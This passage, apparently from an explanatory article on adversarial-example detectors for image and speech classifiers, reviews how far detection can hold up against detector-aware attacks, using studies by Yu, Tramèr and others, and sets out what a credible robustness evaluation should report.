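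A detector can pass the check and still be defeated. Another CIFAR-10 detector passed because its results implied a robust accuracy of 66%, well below the best classifier's 79%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated it in 2020. The check also can't be applied to an AUROC alone, because an AUROC doesn't give the error rates at any one threshold. The theorem doesn't apply to adversarial patches if their size is measured as the number of adjoining pixels they cover, because such sizes don't add up in the way the proof requires.

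Results for defences with mathematical guarantees support the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4 grey levels, and a detector has 37% at up to 8. When these limits are doubled to 8 and 16, the figures are 33% and 32%.

### What a detector can still achieve

Yu and colleagues claim only that their 2019 detector "raises the bar" for attackers, not that it is impossible to evade. The detector measures how much the classifier's output changes when random noise is added and how many steps a gradient attack needs to change the predicted class. A clean photograph usually keeps its class under random noise but loses it after a few attack steps. Yu and colleagues expected perturbed images to fail at least one of these two tests, because making an image more stable under noise tends to move it further from other classes.

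The evaluation used six attacks designed with knowledge of the detector, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of about 26 grey levels. In the worst case, the detector caught 49% of the attacked images at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at a rate of 10%. Against attackers who didn't know about the detector and had a budget of about 8 grey levels, it caught at least 97.6% while flagging only 5% of clean images. Checking a clean image took about five seconds, far longer than computing an input statistic.

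Tramèr and colleagues re-tested the detector in 2020. Their attacks reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to below 1%, and the detector caught none of them. The 49% was therefore the worst case only among the attacks that Yu and colleagues had tried.

A weaker version of their argument still holds. Fooling both the classifier and the detector takes a perturbation at least as large as fooling the classifier alone. How much larger it has to be depends on the detector. For speech, evading *DistriBlock* took much more noise, but fairly small changes were enough to evade the simple transformations in *WaveGuard*.

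*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes a similar argument for a detector that watches for suspicious series of queries. An existing attack designed to evade such detectors succeeded only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that any other attack designed with knowledge of the detector would need similarly large changes, but one attack is limited evidence for this. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reuse an attack designed for an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

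A simple statistic can stop people who copy published adversarial images or run standard attack software without checking for a detector. The benefit depends on how common such attackers are, which laboratory tests cannot measure. Keeping the statistic secret may help, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that adversarial examples transfer from one detector to another.

A detector can also complement a robust model, as the residual filter did for the adversarially trained MNIST network. A filter in front of an unchanged classifier rejects some clean images, but it cannot cause new misclassifications because it only removes inputs. Training a model together with a new defence can cause them. In one case, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a model that combined adversarial training with a new defence to 32%, while adversarial training alone kept accuracy above 40%.

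Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network on detector-aware attacks to check the classifier's answers. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 39% to 47% of new detector-aware attacks that had a budget of 8 grey levels. Without training on such attacks, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 82% to 1%.

Against an attack with an L2 limit, the second network detected fewer than 3% of images on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 62% on STL-10, which has larger images. Image size may explain part of the gap, because the limit was the same for all three datasets. It allows an RMS change of about 14 grey levels in a 32 × 32-pixel image but less than 5 in a 96 × 96 one, the original size of STL-10 images.

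### What a credible evaluation reports

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that most papers proposing defences are quickly shown to be wrong, in large part because defences are hard to test. An evaluation should state what the attacker knows, which norm limits the perturbation and how large the perturbation can be. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that researchers should finish the defence before designing an attack that takes it into account, and repeat the test if they change the defence.

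Standard attack software cannot replace this work because, according to Tramèr and colleagues, tools such as AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors. They recommend that a paper's main results cover only attackers who know about the detector, and that results against other attackers go in an appendix. Results against attackers who don't know about the detector are still useful if it is meant only to stop careless attackers and the paper limits its claim to that use. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests against familiar attacks, four attacks absent from training, and attackers who know the detector.

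The evaluation should also show that the attacks worked. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that every image they counted had fooled the classifier and stayed within the perturbation limit, and they report attack success rates of 96.4% to nearly 100%. Without such figures, readers can't tell whether a detector seems robust only because the attacks were weak.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends that evaluations with several attacks use the most successful attack on each image. Suppose one attack evades a detector on images 1 to 6 of ten and another on images 5 to 10. The detection rate is 40% for each attack, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on all ten images. Yu and colleagues' 49% was the lowest of six averages, so the rate calculated image by image would have been the same or lower.

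The evaluation should give the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate at one threshold, so that readers can apply Tramèr's check. Robust accuracy with detection would be better, but it counts the rejection of a slightly altered image as a success. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that rejections are harmful in some applications and includes a penalty for them in its measure of error. The penalty could be large for a noise statistic, because a detector strict enough to reject very faint perturbations would probably also reject many photographs that are merely grainy or sharpened.
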